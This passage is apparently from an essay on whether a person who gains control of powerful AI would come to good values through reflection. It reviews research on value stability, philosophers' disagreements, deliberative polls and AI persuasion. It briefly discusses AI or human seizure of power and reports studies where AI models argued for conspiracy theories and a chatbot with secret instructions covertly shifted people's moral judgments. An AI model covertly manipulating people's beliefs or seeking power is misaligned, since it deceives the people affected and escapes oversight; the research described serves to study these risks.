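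Davidson partly agrees with Habryka about what would happen after a takeover. People with dark-triad traits often behave badly because they gain from it, and a world leader with very advanced technology would have less to gain. Davidson therefore thinks that someone who took over might act more morally once their power was secure.

People who are willing to hold power may also be more callous than most. A participant in the discussion of Habryka's essay points out that anyone with a lot of power inevitably hurts some people and fails to help others. This distresses a normal person, and is one reason many people are afraid of power. Someone who doesn't mind hurting people has one less reason to avoid power.

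Habryka replies that most of the selection must be for competence. Whether that is reassuring depends on how common the dangerous traits are in the general population and how much they help people gain power. Suppose 1% of people have a trait such as a lasting enjoyment of other people's suffering. For 10% of rulers to have it, people with the trait must be 11 times as likely to become rulers as people without it.

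To see why, suppose that in a country of 10 million people, 100,000 have the trait and 9.9 million don't. Ten people become rulers, one with the trait and nine without it. That is one ruler for every 100,000 people with the trait and one for every 1.1 million without it, so people with the trait are 11 times as likely to become rulers.

In general, if a fraction p of people have the trait and it makes them k times as likely to rule, the fraction of rulers with the trait is

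kp / (kp + 1 − p)

| How many times likelier the trait makes someone to rule (k) | Share of rulers with it, if 1% of people have it | Share of rulers with it, if 5% of people have it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% |
| 11 | 10% | 37% |
| 50 | 34% | 72% |

Habryka's guess of about 3% for Putin having a taste for torture would fit a trait that 1% of people have and that makes them three times as likely to rule. If only one person in a thousand has the trait, it would have to make them about 31 times as likely to rule. But his guess is about Putin in particular, so it may also draw on what he has read about Putin's life.

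A ratio of 11 can build up from smaller advantages, because people usually get to the top in several stages. If a trait doubles someone's chance of getting past each of four stages, it makes them 16 times as likely to get past all four. The trait could also help at one stage and hurt at another.

Habryka could be right that selection is mostly for competence, and the ratio could still be 11. Narrowing Russia's roughly 145 million people down to one takes about 27 halvings, while multiplying someone's odds of ruling by 11 takes about three and a half doublings. Nearly all the remaining selection could be for intelligence, energy, luck and political skill, and one ruler in ten would still have a trait that only one person in a hundred has. Habryka's guess that Putin is at around the 90th percentile of evil implies a similar amount of selection, since reducing a group to a tenth of its size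 takes a little over three halvings.

Neither Davidson nor Habryka measures the ratio, and the experiments on power don't help, because they give power to people who didn't fight for it. Estimating it properly would require giving rulers and everyone else the same personality test, and rulers have little reason to answer honestly. Experts can rate a leader from a distance, but they mostly know him by his public conduct, which his circumstances may explain. They might have rated Leopold benevolent if they had seen only his record in Belgium, but would have called him a monster if they had seen only his record in the Congo. The evidence here neither supports nor rules out a ratio as high as 11.

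Davidson observes that whether an AI seizes power depends more on its respect for rules and other people's rights than on its long-term goals, since nearly any ambitious goal is easier to achieve with more power. The same may be true of humans. A person might launch a coup because he wants to rule forever, or because he believes he is saving the world from someone worse. The coup shows that he will break important rules, but it is weaker evidence about what he would do with the galaxies. Davidson guesses, however, that people who break such rules will also be callous and selfish.

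Leopold inherited the Belgian throne, and Kim Jong-il took over from his father. Unlike Stalin, neither had to win an open contest that rewarded ruthlessness, though they may have inherited some of their fathers' traits. Both still treated people terribly. Selection for ruthlessness is therefore not the only concern, since a controller who came to power by accident could also be dangerous.

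## How stable moral differences are, in ordinary adults and in philosophers

A controller begins reflecting with the values she already has, however she comes to power. If people's moral differences fade with age, or with decades of thinking about ethics, more reflection might remove them. If the differences last, each person may keep returning to her own point, as in the third version of the random-walk model. Social scientists have tracked how much ordinary adults' values change over years, and other researchers have studied philosophers, whose job is about as close to idealization as ordinary life gets.

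### What stability and heritability measure

Rank-order stability is how far people keep their position relative to one another on a trait, such as generosity, over time. Researchers usually report it as a correlation between two surveys of the same people. A correlation of 1 means that the most generous person in the first survey is still the most generous in the second, and so on down the list, while a correlation of 0 means that the first survey doesn't help predict the order in the second.

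The correlation between people's earlier and later scores measures how well they keep their relative positions, not how far apart they are. Suppose three people score 2, 5 and 8 on how much they care about strangers, and long reflection brings them to 4.9, 5 and 5.1. The correlation is exactly 1, but the gap between the highest and the lowest has shrunk from 6 points to 0.2. If the three had instead swapped scores with one another, the correlation would be lower, but they would be as far apart as before.

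A whole group can also change while its members keep roughly the same rank order. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* followed medical students for six years. Their agreeableness scores in the first and last years correlated at 0.50, a little below the average of 0.56 for all five traits studied. Yet the average student's agreeableness rose by about 0.7 standard deviations, a large change.

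Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within some population, that goes with genetic differences between people. The classic way to estimate it compares identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary:

h² = 2 × (r_identical − r_fraternal)

If identical twins' scores correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins' at 0.3, h² is 0.4. The method assumes that identical twins don't have more similar upbringings than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait.

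Even a perfect estimate of heritability wouldn't tell us how someone's values would change if they learned more or thought harder. Short-sightedness is highly heritable, but glasses correct it. The language you grow up speaking has almost nothing to do with your genes, but you will probably speak it all your life. Similarly, a heritable taste for revenge might vanish once someone saw clearly what it led to, while a religion learned from parents might survive any amount of thought.

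Both numbers come from people living ordinary lives, without an AI that answers their questions and helps them change in ways they endorse. They are still useful, because a moral difference that hardly changes in a decade of news, arguments and new experiences probably doesn't come from a mistake that one conversation would clear up.

### How much adults' values change

Much of the research uses a model by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* explains that values in this model are broad goals that guide people in many situations. The ten basic values, such as benevolence, power and conformity, fall into four groups: openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement and self-transcendence. Self-transcendence is the most relevant to a controller because it covers concern for other people's welfare.

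*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* reports seven surveys of an adult panel between 2008 and 2020. The average correlation between consecutive surveys, one to three years apart, was about 0.53. Over the full 12 years it was 0.44. Universalism (concern for all people and for nature) was among the more stable values at 0.47, and power was the least stable at 0.38.

A correlation of 0.53 makes people look rather changeable. But if their values had really moved that much between surveys, and each move had lasted, the changes would have piled up. The correlation over 12 years would then be roughly the product of the six correlations between neighboring surveys:

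0.532 × 0.529 × 0.541 × 0.549 × 0.525 × 0.525 ≈ 0.023

The actual figure is about nineteen times as large. So most of the change between surveys must have been temporary or due to imprecise answers, and people's underlying values changed much less than their answers did.

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much less. Suppose the correlation after t years is

r(t) = ρsᵗ

where ρ is how reliably the questionnaire measures a value and s is the fraction of the underlying correlation that survives each year. If neighboring surveys are two years apart on average, the two figures of 0.53 and 0.44 imply that ρ is about 0.55 and s about 0.98. The correlation between people's underlying values at the start and end of the 12 years would then be about 0.8.

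If the underlying correlation kept shrinking by 2% a year, it would fall to about 0.15 after a century, and little of a person's original values would remain after a few centuries of reflection. But the correlation might instead level off, because people keep returning to settled positions. The two averages are consistent with both possibilities, and the difference would matter a great deal to someone choosing between controllers.

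Values seem to be less stable in young adults. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* used German panels that began in 1990, when the participants were about 21. Correlations between the early surveys were around 0.5. When the participants were in their mid to late 40s, the correlations were 0.65 for openness to change, 0.72 for conservation and 0.64 for self-enhancement. People's values may become more stable with age, though older people may also just answer more carefully.

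People's values can remain stable during a crisis. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* reports correlations between two surveys ranging from 0.71 for self-transcendence to 0.78 for self-enhancement, and the average importance of each broad value hardly changed. These correlations are higher than the 12-year ones partly because less time passed, and probably also because each broad value combines many questions, which reduces the effect of careless answers.

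### Settled dispositions and active updating

The sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey devised a more direct test of whether people's changes last. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two accounts of how someone answers the same question year after year. In the first, which they call active updating, she starts from her last answer and adjusts it in light of whatever has happened since:

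y(t) = y(t − 1) + v(t)

In the second, the settled dispositions account, she has a fixed tendency U, formed early in life, and events push her away from it only briefly:

y(t) = U + v(t)

The first equation describes a random walk if the pushes v(t) are random. The second describes a person who always returns to her own point.

Three surveys are enough to tell them apart. If people actively update, the second answer is a much better guide to the third than the first answer is, because it already includes everything that has changed. If they have settled dispositions, the first two answers are equally good guides. Kiley and Vaisey therefore predict the third answer with

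y₃ = α + β[φy₂ + (1 − φ)y₁]

where φ is the weight on the more recent answer. φ should be 0.5 for settled dispositions and move toward 1 as active updating becomes more common. β measures how predictable people are overall.

They applied this to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, using panels that ran between 2006 and 2014. People in each panel were interviewed three times over four years. They found no evidence of any lasting change on 75 of the questions, about 40%. Most values of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6.

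One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second surveys. If all these changes had been temporary or accidental, about half (129) would have given the new answer again in the third survey, but 147 did. So about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, showed signs of a lasting change of mind. For most questions this share was below 1% over two years, and it was never above 5%.

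A later analysis of more than 500 questions from the same survey, with a different statistical method, found even stronger evidence for settled dispositions.

The exceptions included all six questions about gay rights, which showed lasting change at a time when many politicians were changing their positions too. People were also more likely to make a lasting change in something public, such as their political party or how often they went to church, than in a private attitude. Someone who starts going to church makes friends there, which gives her a reason to keep going. A controller could similarly surround herself with people or AI systems that reinforced a new value, or just as easily an old one.

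After the age of 30, people's general political outlook, meaning how liberal or conservative they called themselves, no longer showed any signs of lasting change. Most people who might gain control of a powerful AI are older than that.

This is good evidence that adults seldom change their values much in the ordinary course of life, but weaker evidence about convergence. Imprecise answers look like temporary changes, so they push φ toward 0.5 and hide some real updating. And if everyone moved halfway toward the average while keeping their places relative to one another, the change wouldn't affect φ, because β would capture it. Four years is also a short time. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six longer-running panels because other research has found that people's attitudes change after major life events. Its model allows for both a lasting influence from childhood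 and continued change in adulthood.

Hardly any of these people were trying to find out what they would want on reflection. Someone who has given the same answer about abortion for twenty years may have thought about it constantly or not at all.

### Moral foundations and political outlook

Some psychologists have looked for deeper moral differences beneath people's opinions. According to moral foundations theory, popularized by Jonathan Haidt, people share several innate moral concerns, such as preventing harm, fairness, loyalty, respect for authority and purity, but weigh them differently. In this theory, liberals care mostly about harm and fairness, while conservatives care more evenly about all of them. If these weights were fixed early in life and partly genetic, reflection might not easily remove the differences between people.

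In *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations*, Smith, Alford and colleagues reasoned that if moral foundations theory explains political ideology, people's moral foundations should be relatively stable. They tested this on Australian twins. Kevin Smith had set out to show that the foundations were heritable, stable and able to predict ideology, but the team found little sign of heritability or stability despite looking hard at the data, according to the University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Study shakes foundation of morals’ role in political ideology*.

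In a reply on his website, The Righteous Mind, Haidt objected that the very short questionnaire from around 2008 measured the foundations so poorly that there was effectively no first measurement to compare with the better one from around 2010. In his view, the data show little about heritability and nothing about stability.

That is a serious objection, because a poor questionnaire makes any trait look unstable. If people's moral foundations hadn't changed at all, but the first questionnaire had a reliability of 0.2 and the second 0.7, the highest correlation the researchers could expect would be √(0.2 × 0.7), or about 0.37. Poor measurement also lowers estimates of heritability, since random errors make even identical twins look different. So the study casts doubt on the claim that moral foundations are fixed, but it doesn't show that they are easy to change.

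Political outlook may be more basic than moral foundations. Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019) found that people's political beliefs predict their moral foundations. They cite earlier research suggesting that political judgments are intuitive, emotional and influenced by genes. They also suggest that whatever shapes ideology may shape moral choices that have little to do with politics. This fits the finding that political outlook settles by about age 30.

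It is hard to say whether this makes convergence less likely. If a woman's political loyalties are deeply rooted and her moral principles follow from them, new moral arguments might not change her views much. But she might be dismayed to learn that she had chosen her principles to suit her party. Whether she then gave them up would depend on whether she endorsed her loyalty to the party.

### What philosophers agree about

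Ordinary adults may keep their moral views because they seldom examine them. Philosophers' views should therefore be better evidence of what reflection does, at least if a few decades of arguing with well-informed colleagues counts as reflection.

The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers asked their colleagues 30 questions in the 2009 PhilPapers Survey, and expanded it to 100 questions in 2020. Of the 7,685 philosophers they invited to the second survey, 1,785 (23%) finished it. One question was about the three main families of moral theory. Consequentialists judge acts only by their outcomes, deontologists think some acts are wrong even when they would have the best outcome, and virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do. In 2020, 25% chose only virtue ethics, 21% only consequentialism and 20% only deontology. Most of the others combined theories or preferred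 something else.

Two comparisons with 2009 are possible. One covers similar leading departments in both years, and the other covers only individuals who answered both times.

| View | Similar departments, 2009 | Similar departments, 2020 | Same people, 2009 | Same people, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 25.9% | 22.5% | 22.8% | 20.8% |
| Consequentialism | 23.6% | 21.3% | 29.4% | 23.7% |
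| Virtue ethics | 18.2% | 18.2% | 16.0% | 18.7% |
| Other | 32.3% | 38.0% | 31.8% | 36.8% |

Part of the rise in "other" probably happened because the 2020 survey made it easier to give more than one answer.

Among philosophers in similar departments who chose exactly one of the three moral theories, the chance that two picked at random had chosen the same one was 34% in both 2009 and 2020. The lowest possible chance with three options is 33.3%, so these philosophers disagreed about moral theory almost as much as possible, and they came no closer to agreement in 11 years.

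On most questions, the balance of opinion among the people who answered both surveys shifted by less than 2 points. This suggests that philosophers don't often change their minds, but it doesn't prove it, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If fifty deontologists and fifty consequentialists had swapped views, the totals would not have changed.

The labels are also crude. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers accept the complaint that the options they offered often overlapped and left out other views. A consequentialist and a deontologist may agree about nearly every decision they face, and two consequentialists may disagree about which outcomes are good.

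Philosophers agree more about some particular questions. About 82% think abortion in the first three months is permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 13% think it isn't. But they split almost evenly on eating meat, with 48% finding it acceptable and 45% vegetarian or vegan in principle. Some of the agreement may come from a shared political outlook, since 84% of a separate sample of philosophers placed themselves left of center. Surveys of philosophers also tend to exaggerate disagreement, because they leave out questions that nearly all philosophers would answer the same way, such as whether it is wrong to torture people for fun.

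In the same survey, 77% of philosophers said they would not enter an "experience machine", which would give them whatever experiences they liked but cut them off from the real world, and 13% said they would. Like Carlsmith's friends, the 13% could be disastrous controllers by Yudkowsky's standards if they wanted the same for everyone. Philosophers were also divided between internalism about moral motivation (41%) and externalism (39%), so there is no expert consensus that a dictator who learned the moral truth would want to act on it.

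### Whether expertise makes moral judgments more reliable

Philosophers might disagree because they have fundamentally different values, or because even experts make mistakes. Experiments that vary the order of moral cases help show how often people make one kind of mistake, which is letting the order affect their judgments.

The cases usually involve a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one version, you can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one person instead. In another, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Many people would turn the trolley but not push the man. One possible justification is the doctrine of double effect, under which it can be permissible to cause a death as a side effect of doing good, even where it would be wrong to cause one as a means to the same good.

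The two versions are the same whichever you read first, so the order shouldn't affect your verdict. Many studies had found that such irrelevant details sway ordinary people. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes a common reply, the expertise defense, that nearly all these studies used people without philosophical training and so provided little evidence about trained philosophers. As Tobia et al. point out, this defense works only if philosophers' intuitions are better than other people's, and not just different, in that irrelevant factors influence them less.

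In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested professional philosophers and two comparison groups on cases about double effect, whether harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions, and whether luck affects how much blame someone deserves. The order of the cases affected the judgments of all three groups by similar amounts.

The order in which philosophers saw the cases also affected the general principles they endorsed afterward. Among those who judged the side-track case before the pushing case, 54% rated the two as equally good or bad, and 62% later endorsed the doctrine of double effect. Those who saw the cases in the reverse order were more likely to treat them alike and less likely to endorse the doctrine. Some philosophers seem to have adopted a principle to fit verdicts that depended partly on the order of the cases.

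Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, then tried to get rid of the effect. They used trolley cases and a puzzle about an epidemic, in which people's choices depend on whether a policy is described by how many people it saves or by how many it lets die. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about different versions of the case or different ways of describing it, but this didn't help. Philosophers did no better than academics from other fields, and the effects were no smaller among philosophers who knew about these puzzles, who said they already had a stable opinion, or who claimed expertise on the issue.

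The 2020 PhilPapers Survey confirms the effect on a larger sample. Among philosophers who wouldn't push the man, 84% would turn the trolley if they saw the side-track question first, but only 67% if they saw the footbridge question first. The survey also suggests that the trolley cases are unusual, because none of nine other pairs of related questions, such as those on God and the apparent fine-tuning of the universe for life, showed a reliable order effect.

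So we shouldn't conclude that philosophers' opinions in general depend on how questions happen to be presented. But the trolley results matter, because anyone deciding how an AI may treat people would have to decide whether it may sacrifice a few of them as a means to saving others, which is a question the doctrine of double effect addresses. If a controller's answer depended on which example her tutor used first, two controllers with identical values could run the world by different rules.

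Order effects could help or hurt the case for convergence. A disagreement caused by the order in which people saw two examples is presumably shallow, and an AI could remove it by showing everyone the cases in both orders and pointing out the inconsistency. But people would still have to decide which of their conflicting judgments to keep, and encouraging participants to reflect for a few minutes did not help them with that.

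### Personality and philosophical views

Philosophers could also differ because their temperaments differ. William James thought that a philosopher's temperament biases him more strongly than any of his arguments do, and Nietzsche called every great philosophy the confession of its author.

The best-studied example is extraversion. Extraverts are somewhat more likely to agree with compatibilists that people could be free and responsible for what they do even if all of it is the inevitable result of earlier causes. In *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) asked whether expertise makes this link disappear. They measured expertise with a test of knowledge about the free will debate rather than by job title. Extraversion still predicted the judgments of people who knew the debate well.

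*Extraversion and compatibilist intuitions* (Feltz and Cokely, 2019) combined the results of 25 studies, mostly of people without philosophical training. The link between extraversion and compatibilist intuitions was about 0.22 for cases describing something upsetting, such as a murder, but only 0.09 for abstract questions, such as whether free will is compatible with determinism. The plausible range for abstract questions was −0.05 to 0.23, so there may be no link there, or one as strong as for upsetting cases. Two of the 2011 study's three authors also did this analysis, so it would be reassuring if other groups found the same thing in experts.

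In *The psychology of philosophy*, Yaden and Anderson looked for such links across the whole range of philosophical views. They asked 314 philosophers, most of them professors, the questions from the first PhilPapers Survey, and also asked about their personality, mental health and life experiences, among other things. They found no reliable link between any view and any of the five main personality traits, age, gender or income.

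They did find that philosophers who like numerical information were more likely to be consequentialists (a correlation of 0.22) and less likely to be virtue ethicists (−0.25). Self-reported skill with numbers didn't predict consequentialism. Right-leaning philosophers were less likely to be egalitarians (−0.26), and participants who had used psychedelic drugs more often were less likely to be moral realists (−0.21). These correlations don't show what causes what. A taste for statistics might lead people to consequentialism, or becoming a consequentialist might give them a reason to read statistics.

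Yaden and Anderson found no links with personality, but they acknowledge that they may have missed real effects. Their questionnaire had only two items for each trait. They also compared every trait with 70 possible views, so they set a very strict statistical standard to limit chance findings. With 314 people, no correlation weaker than about 0.19 could meet it.

Byrd's *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike* (2022) used larger samples, of 594 and 705 people, which included both philosophers and people with no philosophical training. Byrd was mainly interested in how readily people question their first answer. One test question was how long 200 nurses would need to measure the blood pressure of 200 patients, if 2 nurses need 2 minutes for 2 patients. The tempting answer is 200 minutes, but the correct answer is 2.

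In the larger sample, people who did better on this test were a little more willing to turn the trolley and kill one person to save five (a correlation of 0.19). That link disappeared once Byrd accounted for training, personality, open-mindedness and other differences. Test scores were not correlated with preferring consequentialism to deontology (0.00). If careful thinking led people toward one moral theory, the more careful thinkers should have favored it. But the test measures only whether people resist a tempting wrong answer, and someone could do that perfectly without ever having thought about ethics.

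In the same analysis, more agreeable people were slightly more egalitarian (a standardized coefficient of 0.13) and slightly less willing to turn the trolley (−0.10). Having or working toward a philosophy PhD was more strongly associated with egalitarianism (0.27). Together, the variables Byrd measured accounted for about 15% of the variation in political views and 7% in answers to the trolley problem.

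### Whether a career in philosophy resembles idealization

The extraversion result supports the claim that training leaves the influence of personality in place, but only for one kind of judgment. A correlation of 0.22 also accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's judgments (0.22² ≈ 0.05), so nearly all the disagreement would remain even if reflection removed the influence of extraversion completely.

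Better questionnaires might reveal stronger links. If the measures of both personality and philosophical views had a reliability of 0.6, an observed correlation of 0.22 would correspond to a true one of

0.22 / √(0.6 × 0.6) ≈ 0.37

which accounts for about 13% of the variation. That is still a small part. In Yaden and Anderson, in *The prejudices of philosophers*, the two researchers don't doubt that weighing arguments impartially accounts for most of how philosophers arrive at their views.

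That may be true, but it doesn't much help the case for convergence. Philosophers have mostly read the same arguments and still divide about equally among three theories. If temperament doesn't explain the split, perhaps the arguments leave so much open that teachers, friends and luck determine the rest. Moorhouse and MacAskill's free parameters would produce this pattern.

A defender of convergence can reply that a human career is far too short, and too full of mistakes, to stand in for idealization. The order effects support this reply, because philosophers who can't keep their verdicts on two trolley cases consistent are far from having perfectly coherent values. Philosophers also have reasons to keep disagreeing, which a controller wouldn't have. They make their names by defending distinctive positions, and it is embarrassing to give up a theory they have spent years defending in print.

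Slow convergence would also be very hard to detect. Suppose reflection closes 1% of the remaining gap between people each year. After the 11 years between the two PhilPapers Surveys, about 90% of the gap would remain, and a survey in which people choose between three labels might not show the change. After 1,000 years, less than 0.01% would remain.

But the same reasoning makes slow divergence just as hard to refute, so it can't support either side. Philosophers also inherit more than two thousand years of arguments, and can learn in a month what took Kant decades to work out. This hasn't led them to agree on moral theory, although it may have helped them reject many bad reasons for particular views.

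Philosophers also have unusually good conditions for reaching agreement. Most of those surveyed work in a few rich, English-speaking countries, and most have chosen a career that rewards changing your mind when you meet a better argument. A controller and the people she rules might have none of this in common. But she could have an AI that knew every relevant fact and noticed every inconsistency, which no philosopher has had for more than a small part of a career.

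The defender therefore seems right that a career can prove little, but no one has observed convergence, so it remains a hope. On the present evidence, a controller who spent forty years studying ethics with excellent human teachers would probably end up in one of several camps, and it would be hard to predict which from the quality of the arguments.

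## What information and deliberation do to moral disagreement

Experiments can give people a little of the knowledge and discussion that idealization requires. Researchers have given people balanced facts, had them spend a weekend talking with people who disagreed with them, and had an AI respond to their reasons one by one. If a little knowledge and discussion brings people closer to agreement, more might bring them closer still. But most of these experiments measured opinions about policies or facts, not what people value for its own sake.

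### A weekend with the other side

In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of the public, bring them together for a few days of discussion, and survey them again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes one called "America in One Room", which brought 526 registered American voters to Dallas in September 2019. The participants read arguments for and against 47 policy proposals, discussed them in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another. A control group of 844 people answered the same surveys but did not attend.

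Democrats and Republicans had been sharply divided over 26 of the proposals. On 22 of these, the average members of the two parties ended the weekend closer together. Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10, and some of the gaps between the parties' average ratings changed like this:

| Proposal | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | 4.7 | 2.9 |
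| Give every newborn a government bond | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Commit to the Paris climate agreement | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 4.6 | 5.0 |

The average gap across all 26 proposals fell from about 3.9 points to 3.0. That is a large drop for one weekend, but about three-quarters of the disagreement remained.

Some of the new agreement was clearly about means. Support for the newborn bonds fell from 62% to 21% among Democrats and from 15% to 5% among Republicans. Democrats had worried about the cost of several of the economic proposals. They presumably still wanted poor children to have a good start, and had only changed their minds about how to provide it.

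The shift on immigration is harder to interpret. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to go home before applying fell from 79% to 40%. Many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances, and their experiences came up in the discussions. Republicans may have learned something about what the policy would do, or they may have started to care more about the people it would affect. Only the second would change what they valued for its own sake, and answers to a policy question don't show which happened.

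Participants also came to like their opponents more. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' warmth toward Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' warmth toward Democrats rose from 20 to 35. This might matter more to the people a controller rules than her opinions about taxes, because if she dislikes them less, she has less reason to deny them what they want.

Information alone seems to change opinions much less than information combined with discussion. Fishkin and colleagues report that in earlier deliberative polls, people who received the information without the discussion hardly changed their opinions. If the same is true of a controller, an AI that only gave her information might barely change her views.

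According to Helena's *America in One Room: Democratic Reform*, all three national events of this kind have reduced polarization. But the effects of the 2019 event mostly faded. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues asked the policy questions again ten months later (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, 2024). Over the weekend, the average participant had moved 1.17 points in a liberal direction on immigration and 0.53 points in a conservative direction on the economy. By July 2020, only 0.34 and 0.07 points of these shifts remained, and the effect on policy opinions seems to have disappeared when participants are compared with the control group. Participants still voted differently from the control group, perhaps because the weekend had made them more interested in politics.

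People who return to their old opinions within a year resemble the people with settled dispositions in Kiley and Vaisey's research. But these participants also went home to their usual friends and news sources during a bitter election campaign, which may have led them to return to their old opinions.

### Talking to people who already agree

Other kinds of discussion push people apart. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a "law of group polarization", under which people who lean the same way tend to become more extreme when they talk to one another. Fishkin and colleagues summarize his two explanations. Most of the arguments people hear in such a group favor the side they were already on, and people adjust their views to keep up with their friends.

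Sunstein and two colleagues had residents of liberal Boulder, Colorado, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions with one another, and had residents of conservative Colorado Springs do the same. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative.

Deliberative polls try to prevent both effects. The briefing papers cover each side, moderators bring up arguments nobody has mentioned, and participants give their final opinions in confidential questionnaires. A controller might have none of these safeguards. If she chose advisers who shared her outlook, or AI systems trained to please her, she could reflect for a very long time under conditions like those in the Colorado Springs discussion groups.

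### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

Even a balanced discussion may not bring people's preferences together. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) examined thirteen issues from nine deliberative polls in the United States, Britain and Australia, including how Texas should get its electricity.

Suppose people discuss how to rank coal, natural gas and wind. They might come to see the options as points on a line, with cheap, dirty coal at one end, clean, expensive wind at the other, and gas in between. People who care most about cost then rank coal first and wind last. People who care most about the environment do the reverse, and nobody ranks gas last. Political scientists call rankings that fit a line like this single-peaked. Such rankings are useful in a democracy because they rule out cycles, in which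 one majority prefers coal to gas, another prefers gas to wind, and a third prefers wind to coal.

List and colleagues found that the largest share of participants whose rankings all fit a single line rose by an average of 10 percentage points. The share rose by about 14 points on issues the public had hardly thought about, but it didn't rise on the three most prominent issues, which included the future of the British monarchy. The rise was also larger among participants who knew more by the end, which suggests that they weren't just copying politicians they liked.

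To measure agreement itself, List and colleagues used

A = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²

where p₁ is the share of people whose first choice is option 1, and so on for all k options. A is roughly the chance that two people picked at random have the same first choice. If 60% prefer wind, 30% gas and 10% coal, A is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. After deliberation, A rose in only four of the thirteen cases, and on average it fell by about 0.05. So participants tended to understand better what divided them, but they were slightly more divided.

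Three of the thirteen cases asked people to rank broad goals, such as low cost, environmental quality and a reliable supply. These goals are closer to values than policies are, though most people want reliable electricity for the sake of something else. The rankings of goals also became more single-peaked, by 12 points on average.

A shared line helps voters because a majority can settle on the option in the middle. It does little for people under a controller. She could fully understand that she and they disagree about how much comfort to give up for beauty, and still choose the point on the line that she prefers.

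### Whether better reasoners disagree more

Some psychologists have argued that knowledge and skill can make political disagreement worse. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, showed people the results of an imaginary test of a skin cream. Of the 298 patients who used the cream, 223 (75%) got better, compared with 107 of the 128 (84%) who didn't use it. The cream looks effective because 223 is the larger number, even though a smaller share of the patients who used it got better.

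Other participants saw the same numbers presented as evidence about whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime. People who were good with numbers usually got the skin cream question right. On the handgun question, they did much better when the right answer suited their politics, so the most skilled liberals and conservatives were further apart in their answers than the least skilled. Kahan thinks this happens because people accept an easy wrong answer if they like it and use their skill to look for a better one if they don't.

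If skill generally made people's reasoning more partisan, that would be bad for convergence, because a controller with a brilliant AI could find a flaw in every argument she disliked. But *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson et al., 2021) repeated the experiment and did not find this effect. The original result also concerns people who stop checking too early. An AI that worked out the percentages every time, whichever side they favored, would remove that error, though the controller would still have to want such an AI.

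### Correcting false beliefs with AI

Conspiracy theories are a hard test of whether evidence can correct beliefs, since many psychologists thought people held them to meet emotional needs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had believers discuss their theories with GPT-4 Turbo, which offered evidence tailored to each person. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. The journal *Science* has since attached an expression of concern to the paper because of inconsistencies in the data (Retraction Watch, *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). A corrected analysis of 2,044 believers, released in September 2026, shows the same 20% drop.

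Later work suggests that the evidence is the cause. In the experiment described in *Just the facts*, 1,297 people each had one of eight versions of the conversation, and most of the variations made little difference. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, also attributes the effect to factual content. Short conversations can evidently weaken beliefs like those Hitler gives up in the hypothetical, but his hatred might outlast those beliefs.

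Conversations with an AI also don't reliably favor the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told AI models to argue either for or against conspiracy theories. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theories, and participants trusted the AI more after it had argued for one. But a later correction undid the damage, and very large changes in belief were more common in the conversations against conspiracy theories. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that true claims had an advantage only in conversation, and only with people who were already confident of their views. The advantage was smaller when the persuader was an AI rather than a human.

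These experiments are about factual questions, which have right answers. If even on those questions the outcome depends partly on what someone told the AI to argue, it probably does on ethical questions too.

### Changing moral judgments with AI

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. One example was a manager promoting a relative who had performed poorly. Each participant then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to try to lower ratings above five and raise ratings below five.

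| Chatbot's aim | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgment | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| More lenient judgment | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| None (neutral conversation) | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

People who give an unusually high or low rating often give a more ordinary one next time, which would look like persuasion here. Teng and colleagues say their checks rule this out. The sample is small, but the changes lasted. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, so they probably didn't notice its influence.

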